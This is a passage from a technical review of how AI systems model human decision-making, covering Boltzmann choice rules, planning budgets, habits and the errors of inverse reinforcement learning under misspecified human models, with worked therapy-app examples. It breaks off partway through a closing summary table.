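The researchers trained a neural network on recorded games to predict level-0 people's moves, rather than assuming that these people take the shortest route. On new players it predicted 79% of moves correctly, compared with 45% for a model that assumed optimal play.

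In the main experiment, 400 online workers each played 30 games with one of five AIs. The player and the AI moved around a grid without communicating and earned points only if they reached matching goals. People scored significantly higher with an AI trained for level-1 partners than with any of the others, including one trained for level-0 partners.

The level-1 model is still a rough guide to what individuals think. In a separate test with two possible goals, it matched people's guesses about another player's goal only 58% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. The guesses were right 59% of the time. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from making its goal more obvious. Another experiment supports this. People identified an ordinary AI's goal 55% to 60% of the time, but they identified the goal of an AI trained to make it easy to infer more than 70% of the time.

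### How far the chain goes

The chain of beliefs about beliefs could continue forever, but these models limit its length. The level-1 person thinks about the AI's goal without considering that the AI may be thinking about her. Çelikok and colleagues explicitly stop the recursion by giving each side a ready-made model of the other.

Stopping there rules out people who act to influence the AI's beliefs. Suppose the driver realises that the car learns from her overrides. Overriding it in the middle lane gives her a reward of −1 today, while tolerating that lane gives her −0.5. But if one override would make the car use the slow lane on every later trip, she gains 0.5 each time and is ahead after two more trips. A car that assumes she considers only the present disagreement would overestimate either how frightened she is or how easy she finds overriding.

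Assuming too much reasoning is also a mistake. Yu and colleagues paired their AIs with simulated partners in two versions of the game and measured the average team reward:

| Game and simulated partner | AI trained for level-0 partners | AI trained for level-1 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Shared grid, level-0 partner | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Shared grid, level-1 partner | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Separate grids, level-0 partner | 0.76 | 0.46 |
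| Separate grids, level-1 partner | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Underestimating a player's reasoning was worse than overestimating it when the players shared a grid, but overestimating it was far worse when they had separate grids. Real people did better with the level-1 AI in both versions, but a designer cannot assume the same will be true in a new task.

An AI can also model what a person thinks the AI knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. A teacher may keep placing red and blue cards without noticing that those cards also fit a rule about shape. When the learner inferred that the teacher was probably overestimating its knowledge, it told her what she seemed to be teaching and named another possibility she had not ruled out.

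Among the 30 people in the analysis, teachers chose more informative cards after these messages than after the messages of two simpler learners, and rated the feedback as more useful. But sessions were not significantly shorter, teachers were not significantly more confident, and many could not tell the learners apart.

Even in this small task, Callaghan and colleagues used the nested model only to track beliefs and avoided planning with it, which takes much more computation. They say the amount of computation the method needs is an obstacle to using it for more complex tasks or more detailed models of people.

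## How the person chooses: optimal, noisy and limited planning

A human MDP gives every action a value, but it also needs a rule for how the person chooses between actions based on those values. The fifth assumption is that she uses the same rule every day.

The simplest model assumes that the person always takes the best action. In state s, this is the action a with the highest Q(s, a), the value of taking a and then choosing optimally. The model gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single careless choice contradicts it.

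### The Boltzmann choice rule

The Boltzmann choice rule allows for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal ones. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Only the difference between the two values matters, so values of 101 and 100 give the same percentages.

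Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer. In the earlier example, a therapy session is worth 6.4 to a patient who is one place short of recovery. Skipping today and carrying on tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 6.4, or about 5.7. With β = 5, she does the session on 96% of days. When she is three places short, the two values differ by only about 0.1, and she does the session on 62% of days.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two ways to justify the Boltzmann rule. One is that people perceive the value of each option with some random error. The other is the principle of maximum entropy. Among all rules that earn a given average reward, the Boltzmann rule is the most random, so using it means assuming the least about how people go wrong.

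### Counting the same option twice

Suppose the patient can do her exercises, worth 1, or watch television, worth 0. With β = 1 she exercises 73% of the time. Now she buys a second, identical television. The model has three options, worth 1, 0 and 0, and the chance that she exercises falls to

e / (e + 1 + 1) ≈ 58%

Her preferences have not changed, but the rule gives every option its own share of the probability, so it counts the two televisions separately.

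Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that this is a serious problem in robotics, where the options are often paths through space. Any path has countless near-copies, and some kinds of path have more than others. A wide gap on the right of an obstacle contains more paths than a narrow one on the left, so the rule predicts that people will go right even if they have no preference.

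Their correction, LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

P(o) ∝ exp(R(o)) / Σ over o′ of s(o, o′)

Here R is the reward for the option and s is a similarity score that falls as two options' features differ more. If identical options score 1 and unrelated ones score 0, each television gets half its former weight, and the chance of exercising returns to 73%. If the second activity's similarity to the first is 0.5, the chance is 67%.

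To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw two equally short routes, one on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann rule had predicted 23% for this group, and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

That result is a clear failure for the Boltzmann rule, but it is weaker evidence for LESS, because 37 people are too few to detect a moderate error. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes. LESS also depends on the designer's choice of features, which may treat watching television alone and watching it with her daughter as similar when the patient sees them as very different activities.

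The duplicate problem can affect what an AI does as well as what it predicts. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an AI that tries to increase the number of goals people can reach. They prove that if this AI assumes people follow the Boltzmann rule, it will limit how many options it offers them. With β = 2 and their preferred setting for how much the AI values reliability, the limit is about six. If the option a person wants is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the rule predicts that she will pick it 60% of the time from a menu of six, but only 28% of the time from a menu of 20. The 28% figure might be realistic for someone choosing among 20 pension plans, but it is much too low for someone looking for her own street in an alphabetical list.

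### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann rule also treats each mistake as a fresh accident. If the AI knows the values and the current state, it makes the same prediction whatever the person did before. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A for four days. An AI that knows she wants a short walk still predicts B on the fifth day. (If it didn't know what she wanted, it might wrongly infer that she likes route A.)

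Their alternative is to assume that a person settles on a whole policy and keeps to it. Better policies are more likely, but the person may have settled on a poor one:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the value of the policy π. The AI starts with these probabilities and updates them with Bayes' rule as it watches.

Suppose there are only two routes, B worth 1 and A worth 0, and β = 1. In the model, 27% of people are then A-walkers. Suppose also that everyone takes their usual route nine days in ten. Before observing this walker, the AI estimates a 32% chance that she will take A tomorrow. The estimate rises to 71% after she takes A for one day and 90% after four. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, the estimated chance stays at 27% however often she takes A.

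There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies. The training favoured policies that earned high rewards and differed from one another. They then simulated thousands of games with these policies and trained a second network to predict each action from the ones before it. They needed no human data for this because they already knew the reward.

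The model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann rule predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although it had less than three minutes of each player's play to learn from.

This is good evidence that people's mistakes in the game repeat. The evidence that the model makes an AI a better partner is weaker. AIs trained with it did better than AIs trained with the Boltzmann rule, but they were tested with a program that imitated human players. Giving the AI a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, perhaps because such an AI is harder to train.

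The model also does not show why a person repeats a mistake. Someone may take the long route out of habit or because she thinks the short one is closed, and telling her that the short route is open would help only in the second case.

### How far ahead a person plans

Some mistakes happen because a person stops planning too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route is harder to find, even though the orange one is no further away. The Boltzmann rule cannot explain the change, because it uses the true value of each action and ignores how hard that value is to work out.

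Jacob and colleagues give each person an inference budget, which is how long she runs a planning procedure before acting. The AI cannot observe the budget b, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ over b of P(b) × P(a | s, b)

This takes little computation for planning procedures that improve their answer step by step, because a run of 20 steps also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

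The therapy patient shows why a budget matters. Suppose she is two places short of recovery and looks only one day ahead. A session carries a penalty of 1 and cannot bring recovery by tomorrow, so she skips it. If she looks two days ahead, she sees a chance of recovery, and she values doing the session about 0.6 more than skipping it. If she is three places short, she has to look five days ahead before a session seems worthwhile.

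An app could easily mistake limited planning for impatience. A chart of the route to recovery might be enough to help a patient who had not looked that far ahead, but it would do little for one who had looked and cared only about today.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks:

| Task | Whose behaviour | Accuracy with budgets | Accuracy of the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an exit from a maze | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann) |
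| Describing one of three colours to a partner | People, grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann) |
| Choosing a chess move | People, grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% (a different search setting) |

The budget model's large advantage in the mazes is unsurprising, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the model assumed. With real people, the budgets barely improved the predictions. In the colour game, where the models had to work out which colour the speaker meant, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty instead of skill.

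In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. In the colour game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner will interpret a word. The least successful players seemed to describe colours literally, while the more successful ones sometimes considered what their partner would think. A tutor might find it useful to know a player's budget even if it doesn't improve predictions of the next move.

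### The best choice for a limited mind

A planning budget is one of many limits that can explain mistakes. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) summarises computational rationality as the view that people do what is best for them given the limits of their minds and their experience of the task. On this view, the person follows the highest-value policy that she can carry out within her limits. For example, the forgetful players that Zhu and colleagues simulated look at the same object several times, which is sensible for someone who may forget it.

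*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) examines a model of this kind for someone looking for an item in a drop-down menu. Her limits include what she can see at once and how long each eye movement takes. A reinforcement learning algorithm works out the best way for her to search given these limits.

As with other human MDPs, the main advantage is that a designer can replace a ten-item menu with a grouped 50-item menu and solve the problem again before anyone has used the new menu.

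The usual objection, which also applies to rewards and hidden states, is that a designer can fit any behaviour by adding another limit. If the patient skips exercise every Tuesday, the designer can suppose that she has trouble remembering its benefits on Tuesdays. The survey *Rationality in current era* (2022) accepts that bounded rationality, in its widest sense, covers every poor decision that results from biases or a lack of computing power.

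Making the Boltzmann rule more flexible has a similar effect. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so that people can be more reliable in some situations than in others. Such variation is plausible, but a designer who can choose a separate β for every state can make the rule match any error rate up to 50% in a choice between two actions.

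The objection is much weaker when the limits come from somewhere other than the behaviour they explain. The menu model, for example, takes the durations of eye movements from earlier studies. The chess budgets passed a different kind of check. Jacob and colleagues estimated a budget separately for each time format, and players with more time had larger budgets, although nothing in the method forced this result. A random order would have been a reason to doubt that the budgets measured planning.

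*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) makes the opposite complaint, that the models are too simple. It focuses mainly on AI systems that learn from people's feedback, and argues that models of those people should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but still able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check an AI's answer more carefully than someone using a phone assistant at home. Energy and motivation can also change during a session, and a single β cannot represent any of these differences.

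They call for research but do not test an alternative. They acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning manageable. Each of their three requirements would add parameters, so a model that met them all would need much more data or independent evidence to avoid the objection that it could fit any behaviour.

### Combining habit and planning

A tired patient may not weigh up her options at all. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could assume a person acts out of habit with probability ν and plans the rest of the time:

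P(a | s) = ν × H(a | s) + (1 − ν) × B(a | s)

H is the chance of the action under her habits, and B is its chance under the Boltzmann rule. The paper proposes this to give its AI the right incentives and does not fit it to human data.

Psychologists have long distinguished habit from planning, and *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains the distinction as a trade-off. On the standard account, habits take little effort because the person only has to remember how well each action has worked, but they adjust slowly when circumstances change. Planning adjusts quickly but takes more effort. Time pressure, distraction and mental load make people rely more on habit, according to the research that *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) draws on. In one task in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with a larger working memory tended to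 rely more on planning, with a correlation of about 0.4. If the state includes how tired the patient is, a designer can let ν rise with tiredness instead of assuming that the patient chooses in the same way every day.

It is less clear how habits form. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who learned from rewards. A model combining a fast process based on working memory with a slower, habit-like one explained their learning better than standard reinforcement learning did. Some psychologists think repetition can create a habit even if the action was never rewarded. If so, an app may need to get the patient to repeat her exercises, not only make them more pleasant.

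A different way of combining habit and planning has more evidence behind it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained networks to imitate human players and then added a search for better moves, with a penalty for moving away from what people usually do. For one standard form of the penalty, the best choice rule is

P(a | s) ∝ H(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

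This is the Boltzmann rule with each action weighted by how habitual it is, and λ sets how much habit matters. The two combinations make different predictions about the patient. Suppose that habit alone would have her exercise 10% of the time, with ν = 0.6 and both β and λ equal to 1:

| How much better exercising is than skipping | Boltzmann rule alone | Habit or planning, with probability ν | Planning weighted by habit |
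|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 46% | 94% |

If she acts from habit 60% of the time without considering the reward, no prize can make her exercise more than 46% of the time. If habit only biases her planning, a large enough prize can overcome it. Researchers could test which is true by offering people different prizes for breaking the same habit.

In the games, adding search improved the predictions slightly. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong amateur chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. It rose only from 51.1% to 51.3% for weaker chess players, which makes sense if they plan less.

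The combination made a much larger difference when the model had to complete a whole task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared eight human models in a version of the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant who cannot see the blueprint tries to help. They measured how well each model predicted people's actions when they built alone, using the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each action. They also had each model build houses by itself:

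| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser, approximating the Boltzmann rule | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assuming natural logarithms, an error of 1.98 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 14% to the person's next action. An error of 12.23 means about 0.0005%. Overconfidence may explain some of that gap, since this measure heavily penalises a model when a person takes an action it treated as almost impossible. A lower β might have reduced the gap. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up over a game, so it finished far less of the house than people did.

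Imitation with planning also produced the best assistants when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them with the various human models. Real players rated an assistant trained with this model 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The model was therefore good enough to train a useful assistant. Real players did not try assistants trained with the other human models, so it is unknown whether they would have found those less helpful.

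The imitation part of the model came from just 18 recorded sessions with five people, but all were doing the task the assistant would later help with. A new therapy app has no such recordings of its patients, so it would have to start from a guess about their habits or from a reward-based model that can make predictions before anyone has used the app.

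## Learning the model from behaviour, and the errors that follow

A reward-based model needs the patient's reward, which nobody can observe. Inverse reinforcement learning infers it from what she does.

### From actions to a reward

The usual Bayesian version, as Steinhardt and Evans describe it in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a record of the states a person was in and the actions she took. It also needs an MDP that is complete except for the reward. The AI then takes four steps:

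1. It lists the rewards she might have and gives each one a prior probability.
2. For each reward, it solves the MDP and works out how someone with that reward would behave.
3. It calculates how likely such a person would be to take the recorded actions.
4. It multiplies this likelihood by the prior probability, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols,

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

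The second step needs a human model, which usually combines a fixed discount factor, correct beliefs and the Boltzmann choice rule.

Take the patient who is one place short of recovery, for whom a session lowers her reward by 1 and works half the time. The app assumes that γ is 0.9 and β is 1. Suppose it also assumes that recovery is worth either 10 or 2 to her, and starts by giving each value a probability of 50%. According to the model, she would skip 35% of days if recovery were worth 10, and 52% if it were worth 2. One skipped day therefore lowers the probability that recovery is worth 10 to her from 50% to 40%, and five in a row lower it to 11%.

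### Two patients who behave identically

Now suppose the app doesn't know γ either. Ruth badly wants her shoulder to recover but is very impatient. Clara is patient but doesn't much mind having a sore shoulder.

| | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of recovery | 10 | 1.11 |
| Value of a session, one place short | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of a session, further down the scale | −1 | −1 |
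| Value of a session, one place short, if γ rose to 0.99 | 7.8 | −0.45 |
| Value of a session, one place short, if recovery came the same day | 4.2 | −0.44 |

Skipping is worth 0 to both Ruth and Clara, so each action has the same value for Ruth as for Clara in every state. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives them the same chance of skipping each day, whatever β is, and no record of sessions, however long, could show which of them is using the app.

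The app still has to decide what to do. Practice in imagining the future might get Ruth to exercise, but it would do nothing for Clara. A prize worth 0.6 per session would get either of them to exercise when she is one place short. But the app would be paying Clara to pursue something she hardly wants, and it might do better to leave her alone.

The last row of the table suggests a way to tell Ruth and Clara apart. If a different treatment brought relief on the same day, Ruth would usually take it and Clara would usually refuse. Observing people in several environments, as Nofshin suggests, works here because the app already has the correct model of how both women turn wants into actions, except for one unknown number.

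### When any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into her policy, including all her biases. A planner p and a reward R explain a policy π if

p(R) = π

To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it knows what she would do in every state. Even then, any reward could be hers, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into π. Here are five explanations of a patient who does her therapy every day:

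| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Fairly well | To recover |
| She follows π whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do whatever π does |
| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid whatever π does |
| As badly as the first planner does well | To stay injured |

If the AI picks the wrong explanation, it can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

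When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward gives π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three explanations in the middle of the table need only that program and a few more lines, so they are about as short as possible. The last explanation in the table is the first with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't distinguish between a person who wants to recover and one who wants the opposite.

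They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the three in the middle, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A true account of what someone wants would have to include many facts like this.

### Testing the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true explanation could invent a language that expressed it in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations take little code. Two explanations that are "about as short" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of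 only ten bits would favour the shorter one by about a thousand to one. But with gaps this small, the choice of language could determine which explanation is shorter, so the AI would have no good reason to trust the result.

The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. A critic could reply that brains contain goals and planning, so the shortest program for π might contain them too. The true explanation would then be about as short as the odd ones, but it couldn't be much shorter, so Occam's razor still couldn't pick it out.

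Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the odd explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complicated would rule out the three in the middle, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

Observing her in more environments doesn't help either, because the AI already knows what she would do in all of them. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if he could take a treatment guaranteed to make him stop. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and in denial both predict his choices accurately across a wide range of situations. People choose between these theories using what they know about addiction, and an AI would need to get that knowledge from somewhere other than Bob's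 choices.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that no evidence can change the relative odds of two theories that always make the same predictions, and that either will do for predicting. An app that only has to guess who will exercise tomorrow can therefore use any explanation in the table. But an assistant that tries to get the patient what she wants needs the right one, because it should help her recover if the first explanation is true and keep her injured if the last is.

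Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Even a weak assumption, such as that people don't systematically defeat their own aims, would rule out the last explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they define what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot show.

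Looking inside the person might also help. Suppose a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet from a very confident opponent. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If she were a program, the code might show which estimate she used. For a human, someone would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

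In practice, designers make a much stronger assumption, usually that people are rational apart from random mistakes. This assumption rules out the odd explanations of behaviour, but it is false in well-known ways, so it matters how large the AI's resulting errors can be.

### More data, worse answers

The app described earlier assumes a γ of 0.9 and considers only 10 and 2 for the value of recovery. If its patient is Ruth, who values recovery at 10, then with β = 1 she skips 62% of days. That is closer to the 52% that the model predicts for someone who values recovery at 2. After 30 such days, pooled from patients just like her, the odds on the right answer would typically be about 1 to 60, and after 100 days about 1 to a million, so the app's estimate would be worse than before it had any data.

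In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same thing in simulations. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward well enough to check the AI's answer. They gave each simulated person one bias by altering part of the Bellman equation. Some, for instance, overestimated their control over chance events, while others were too optimistic, disliked losses more than they liked gains, or looked only a few steps ahead. When the AI wrongly assumed that these people followed the Boltzmann rule, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

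When the AI knew the bias, every type except loss aversion had some strength at which biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward she had, so the AI typically gave her true reward a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes leave the road to overtake, but only if she cared enough about speed, so the AI typically gave her true reward a probability of about 50%.

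A designer can rarely know a person's bias exactly, but Chan and colleagues found that getting the type of bias right was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann assumption. Ruth's case shows why this is plausible. An app that assumed a γ of 0.2 would infer that recovery is worth 5 to her, which is half the true value but much closer than the 1.11 it would infer with a γ of 0.9. Real people have several biases at once, though, so even the type may be hard to get right.

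Steinhardt and Evans show how a bias that an AI doesn't model can mislead it. In their example, someone has nine days to do a tedious task, cares about finishing it, and does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, an AI that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes is very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort of doing it. When she does the task, this AI infers that her behaviour was mostly random, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. An AI that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

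### Options the person never had

An AI can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

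The mistake enters through the Boltzmann rule, which compares the chosen option with all the others that the robot thinks she had.

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure how much reward a robot loses by assuming the wrong set of options for a person instead of the right one. In the simulations, the person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred from it how much she disliked lava and long journeys.

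| Who had the best option | How the robot's set compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set | Larger | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's set | Partly different | 2.06 |

Swapping the two sets turns the error in the first row into the error in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel out on average if both are equally likely and the person would choose the same option from either set. Real errors are probably less balanced. For example, a designer can easily forget that a clinic has no evening appointments, and so assume that a patient had more options than she did.

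The typical loss was zero even in the last row, but a few cases were disastrous, with losses of up to 24.7. In these, the person chose the less bad of two bad routes. The robot assumed she had turned down several better ones, so her choice looked like the worst available, and it inferred that she wanted a long journey through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The robot in the peanut example assumes a large set, which includes everything the shopper considered, but it still infers the opposite of what she wants because she considered only one packet.

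### Small errors in the model

All these models had large errors. If small errors could do as much damage, there would be little point in improving human models, since none will ever be perfect.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in a model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a patient can set the resistance on an exercise machine anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI's model allows for her liking of gentle exercise, but not for her odd attraction to settings extremely close to 1. She chooses those settings so rarely that the model still describes her almost perfectly. But if the AI's only record of her is a setting of 1, it will infer that she likes hard exercise. Hong and colleagues show that someone could construct a case like this for any model and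 any record of continuous actions, however small the model's error.

They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to match the data exactly. They also prove a more hopeful result:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states she visits. The number c measures how sharply her actions distinguish one reward from another. Because the error on the left is squared, D has to fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error.

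The result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising an outcome's value has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a small maze where going up is best when the reward at one exit is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also work out limits on D for particular biases, and these can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10, and a γ of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the limit on D is 200. A D that large would mean the model typically underestimates the probability of the person's actions by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

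Their experiments were more encouraging than that limit. Ten people played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from the work on false beliefs, and the researchers trained a network to imitate them. The AI had to use the network's play to infer where the landing pad was. It started with a model of a near-perfect player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation network. As the model got closer to the network, the inferred location became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

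The experiment tested an easy kind of improvement, since each new model moved directly towards the right answer. A real designer might correct one bias but leave another that used to offset it, as in the study by Moore and colleagues, where a more accurate model of the person led to worse help. The AI also had only one number to infer, and the "human" was a network trained on ten people's combined play.

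### Which errors a model can tolerate

A different approach is to ask which errors leave the inferred reward usable, even for the most awkward possible reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an AI with unlimited data:

| The AI assumes | The person actually | What the AI is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The Boltzmann rule | Follows it with a different β | The ranking of all policies |
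| The Boltzmann rule | Makes other mistakes, but takes the best action most often | The best policy |
| Optimal choice | Departs from it in any way | Nothing |
| Either rule | Has a different γ, or different transition probabilities | Nothing |

The second row is reassuring for designers who doubt the exact form of the Boltzmann rule. But it does not cover people who repeat the same mistake, such as the walker who takes the longer route to work nearly every day.

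The last row is more worrying, because designers often choose γ fairly arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct γ doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. However small the error in γ, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can be about 0.5 or more, at which point one is almost no guide to the other.

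Suppose, for example, the AI wrongly infers that each session also makes the patient feel 900 worse on the day and 1,000 better the next day. With a γ of 0.9, these feelings cancel out, because −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. An AI that assumes this γ therefore makes the same predictions with or without them. But if her real γ is 0.91, they no longer cancel, and the inferred reward overvalues each session by 10.

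Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. A reward of 1,000 when a session works and −1,000 when it fails adds nothing on average if the chance of success is 50%. If the chance is really 51%, it adds 20 on average.

Patients with feelings like these are implausible, and a designer can exclude them by limiting the rewards the AI considers. Suppose the app knows that a session gives Ruth a reward of −1 and only has to infer the value of recovery. If it assumes a γ of 0.11 when the true γ is 0.1, it infers a value of 9.1 instead of 10, so a small error in γ causes a limited error in the inferred value. Skalse and Abate agree that such limits might avoid the problem, but point out that the allowed rewards must include the true one.

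They also criticise the hopeful result of Hong and colleagues, which assumes that only one reward fits the data best. This is usually false. The result also measures error by the numerical difference between two rewards, but even a tiny difference can lead to opposite rankings of policies. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for exercising are numerically close, but the first makes exercising the better choice and the second makes skipping it better. Their own measure has the opposite weakness because it ignores the size of a reward. It counts this reversal as the largest possible error, even if the patient barely cares either way.

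The two sets of proofs are compatible. Small errors in the model do limited damage if the designer has already narrowed down the possible rewards correctly, but otherwise they can do almost any amount of damage. A therapy app with two or three unknown numbers may meet that condition, but a general assistant built to learn everything its user wants is much further from meeting it.

### A correct model may not be enough

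Hyperbolic discounting creates a further problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that has a reward of 30. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1 / (1 + t).

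Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she handles this conflict:

- A resolute person sticks to her original plan, so she joins and exercises.
- A naive person joins, then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she won't exercise, so she never joins.

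All three have the same reward and discount function. An AI that assumes the wrong type may conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about being fit.

Skalse and Abate prove that even an AI given her type, her exact discount function and unlimited data on her choices can't generally infer enough about her reward to work out the best policy for someone who has that reward but discounts exponentially. An app meant to help a patient do what she would choose if she weren't biased towards the present may therefore be unable to work out what that is from her choices.

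Their proof for almost all environments doesn't apply when γ equals the weight she gives to a reward one step away. For a hyperbolic discounter, that weight is 1 / (1 + k), the same γ that Moore and colleagues recommend for avoiding missed interventions. Even with that γ, the AI can't find the best policy in some environments. The results cover only tasks that are certain to end, and Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three types best describes real people.

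### What more data can fix

| Source of error | Effect of more data of the same kind | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | They average out, if the best action is still the most common | Nothing else is needed |
| Wrong β | The ranking of her options is right anyway | Estimating β, if the AI must predict how often she slips |
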